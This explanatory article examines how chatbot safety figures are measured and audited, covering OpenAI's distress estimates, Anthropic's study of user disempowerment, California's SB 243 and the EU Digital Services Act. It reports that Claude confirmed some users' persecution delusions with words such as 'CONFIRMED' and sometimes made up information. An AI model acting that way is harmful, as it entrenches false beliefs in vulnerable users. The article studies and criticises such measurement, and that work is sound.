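OpenAI calls these initial estimates and explains in a footnote that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases. It doesn't give the classifiers' error rates or the sample size, which could completely change how the estimates should be interpreted. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.07 percent of healthy users would produce the whole psychosis figure even if nobody had psychosis. Heavy users are more likely to be wrongly flagged. If OpenAI counted a user after a single flagged message, a false-alarm rate of one message in 100,000 would wrongly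 flag about 0.1 percent of people who sent 100 messages that week. The estimates could also be too low, since a classifier misses people who hide their distress.

OpenAI's claim that its October 2025 update cut undesired responses by 65 to 80 percent is hard to interpret because the company doesn't give the rate in ordinary use before the update. A 65 percent cut could mean a fall from 20 percent of replies to 7 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI also agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

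Anthropic has published a more detailed study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used Clio's approach on 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers looked for "disempowerment", meaning that a user comes away with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect the user's own values. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation's potential for disempowerment, from none to severe.

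The risk of distorting a user's beliefs was severe in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Users appeared severely vulnerable in about one in 300 conversations. In 0.048 percent, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, often acting on it. Sharma and colleagues think that last figure is probably an underestimate, because they could count only people who revealed the effect in the same conversation.

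In one cluster, which closely resembles the sister's report, Claude told users they were right about being watched or persecuted, with words such as "CONFIRMED", and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. This shows that a leading chatbot has behaved this way with real users, but not that ChatGPT did so with her brother.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.048 percent figure is narrow, from 0.045 to 0.052 percent, but it accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the model. When the team compared the model's ratings with human ones, more than 95 percent were within one level. On a four-level scale, that counts "severe" as agreeing with "moderate". If a sample contains 1,000 severe and 10,000 moderate conversations, and the model rates every severe one correctly but also calls a tenth of the moderate ones severe, it would report 2,000 severe cases. That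 is twice the true number, even though every rating is within one level. The first screening step lowers the count, since it misses about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases.

The "severe" category includes both conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusion and ones in which it made up information, so 0.076 percent isn't the rate at which Claude endorses delusions.

| Source | What outsiders can check | What they have to trust |
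|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weekly estimates | Little beyond the arithmetic | The sample, the full definitions and the classifiers' accuracy |
| Sharma and colleagues | The prompts, which anyone can run on public chats | The sample and the model's ratings of private chats |
| Anthropic's 2026 pilot | The clusters and tallies, which Anthropic released | Whether the clusters describe the chats fairly |
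| Tucker-Ray and colleagues | The method and the category definitions | That Google applied the method correctly |

More figures are appearing. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in the autumn of 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). The failure in that title came from a separate report. That October, the child-safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that it failed in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). Such tests can't show how many real teenagers the failures have affected.

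### Counts that the law requires

From July 2027, California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, will require companies to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. Companies must also describe how they detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts, and must use evidence-based methods to measure those thoughts. The reports can't contain personal information, and the office will publish data from them online.

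The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. Suppose two companies each have 10,000 users in crisis. One detects 9,000 of them, the other detects 1,000, and both give a hotline number to everyone they detect. The second company reports far fewer referrals and may look safer, although it missed nine times as many people. The law doesn't require companies to report how many cases they missed, how many users they have, or what the chatbot said after giving the number. Changes in a single company's count from year to year are also ambiguous, because referrals rise when more people use the product or when the classifier improves.

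Unlike the California law, the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish indicators of their automated moderation tools' accuracy and possible error rates. These indicators go in the services' content moderation reports. Very large services must report twice a year and pay for an independent audit every year, and both requirements will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027. But the Act defines content moderation as dealing with material that users provide, so OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's own replies don't belong in these reports.

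### How an auditor could test a figure

An auditor can test a company's figure without reading many private conversations. The company should first publish its definitions, including the exact instructions it gives the model that labels chats. Other researchers can then apply them to public or donated chats and see whether they agree with the labels. The company should also keep fixed versions of its definitions. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones, so a fall in the rate could reflect a new definition rather than a safer chatbot. When a definition changes, the company could publish one year's results under both the old and new definitions so that readers can compare them.

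Auditors can use planted conversations to measure a classifier's recall, as well as to check whether chats are missing from an extract. Clinicians could write 200 conversations that clearly meet the definition. Few of these would appear in a random sample of millions, so the company would have to let the auditor add them to the sample after finalizing the classifier. If the classifier flags 180 of the 200, its recall is about 90 percent, with a margin of roughly 4 points either way. This figure will probably be too high because real users may express distress less clearly than clinicians imagine, so donated logs would make a more realistic test.

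To measure precision, someone has to read a random sample of the flagged conversations, under controls like those of a data enclave. In the example with 10,890 flags, an auditor who read 500 would expect to find about 41 real cases, or 8.2 percent. That rate implies about 890 real cases among all the flags. Dividing by the recall of 90 percent to allow for missed cases gives about 990, close to the true 1,000.

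Reading unflagged conversations at random would be much less useful. The classifier missed only 100 cases among 989,110, so the auditor would have to read almost 30,000 conversations to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one. The auditor would do better to concentrate on conversations that scored just below the threshold for a flag.

The auditor should also check which conversations the company left out before counting, such as deleted chats or, in Anthropic's pilot, business customers' chats.

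### A low rate and a single case

An accurate figure can mislead if it is calculated from the wrong group of conversations. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations. In 2,000 of them, users say strangers are following them, and in 600 of those the chatbot agrees. The company could truthfully report that its chatbot endorses such fears in 0.06 percent of conversations. Among conversations in which a user raises such a fear, as the brother did, the rate is 30 percent.

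Real figures vary in the same way. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up around 40 percent of the total. If more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall even if Claude treated people in distress the same way as before.

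A low rate can't disprove a single case either. A chatbot that endorses a delusion in one conversation out of 10,000 still does so 100 times in every million. An authentic log of the chatbot telling the brother he was being followed would prove that it happened, however rare such replies are. The rate matters more when the evidence is weak. If the sister has only her screenshots, a high rate would make them more believable, but someone faking a screenshot could have copied the behaviour from a news report.
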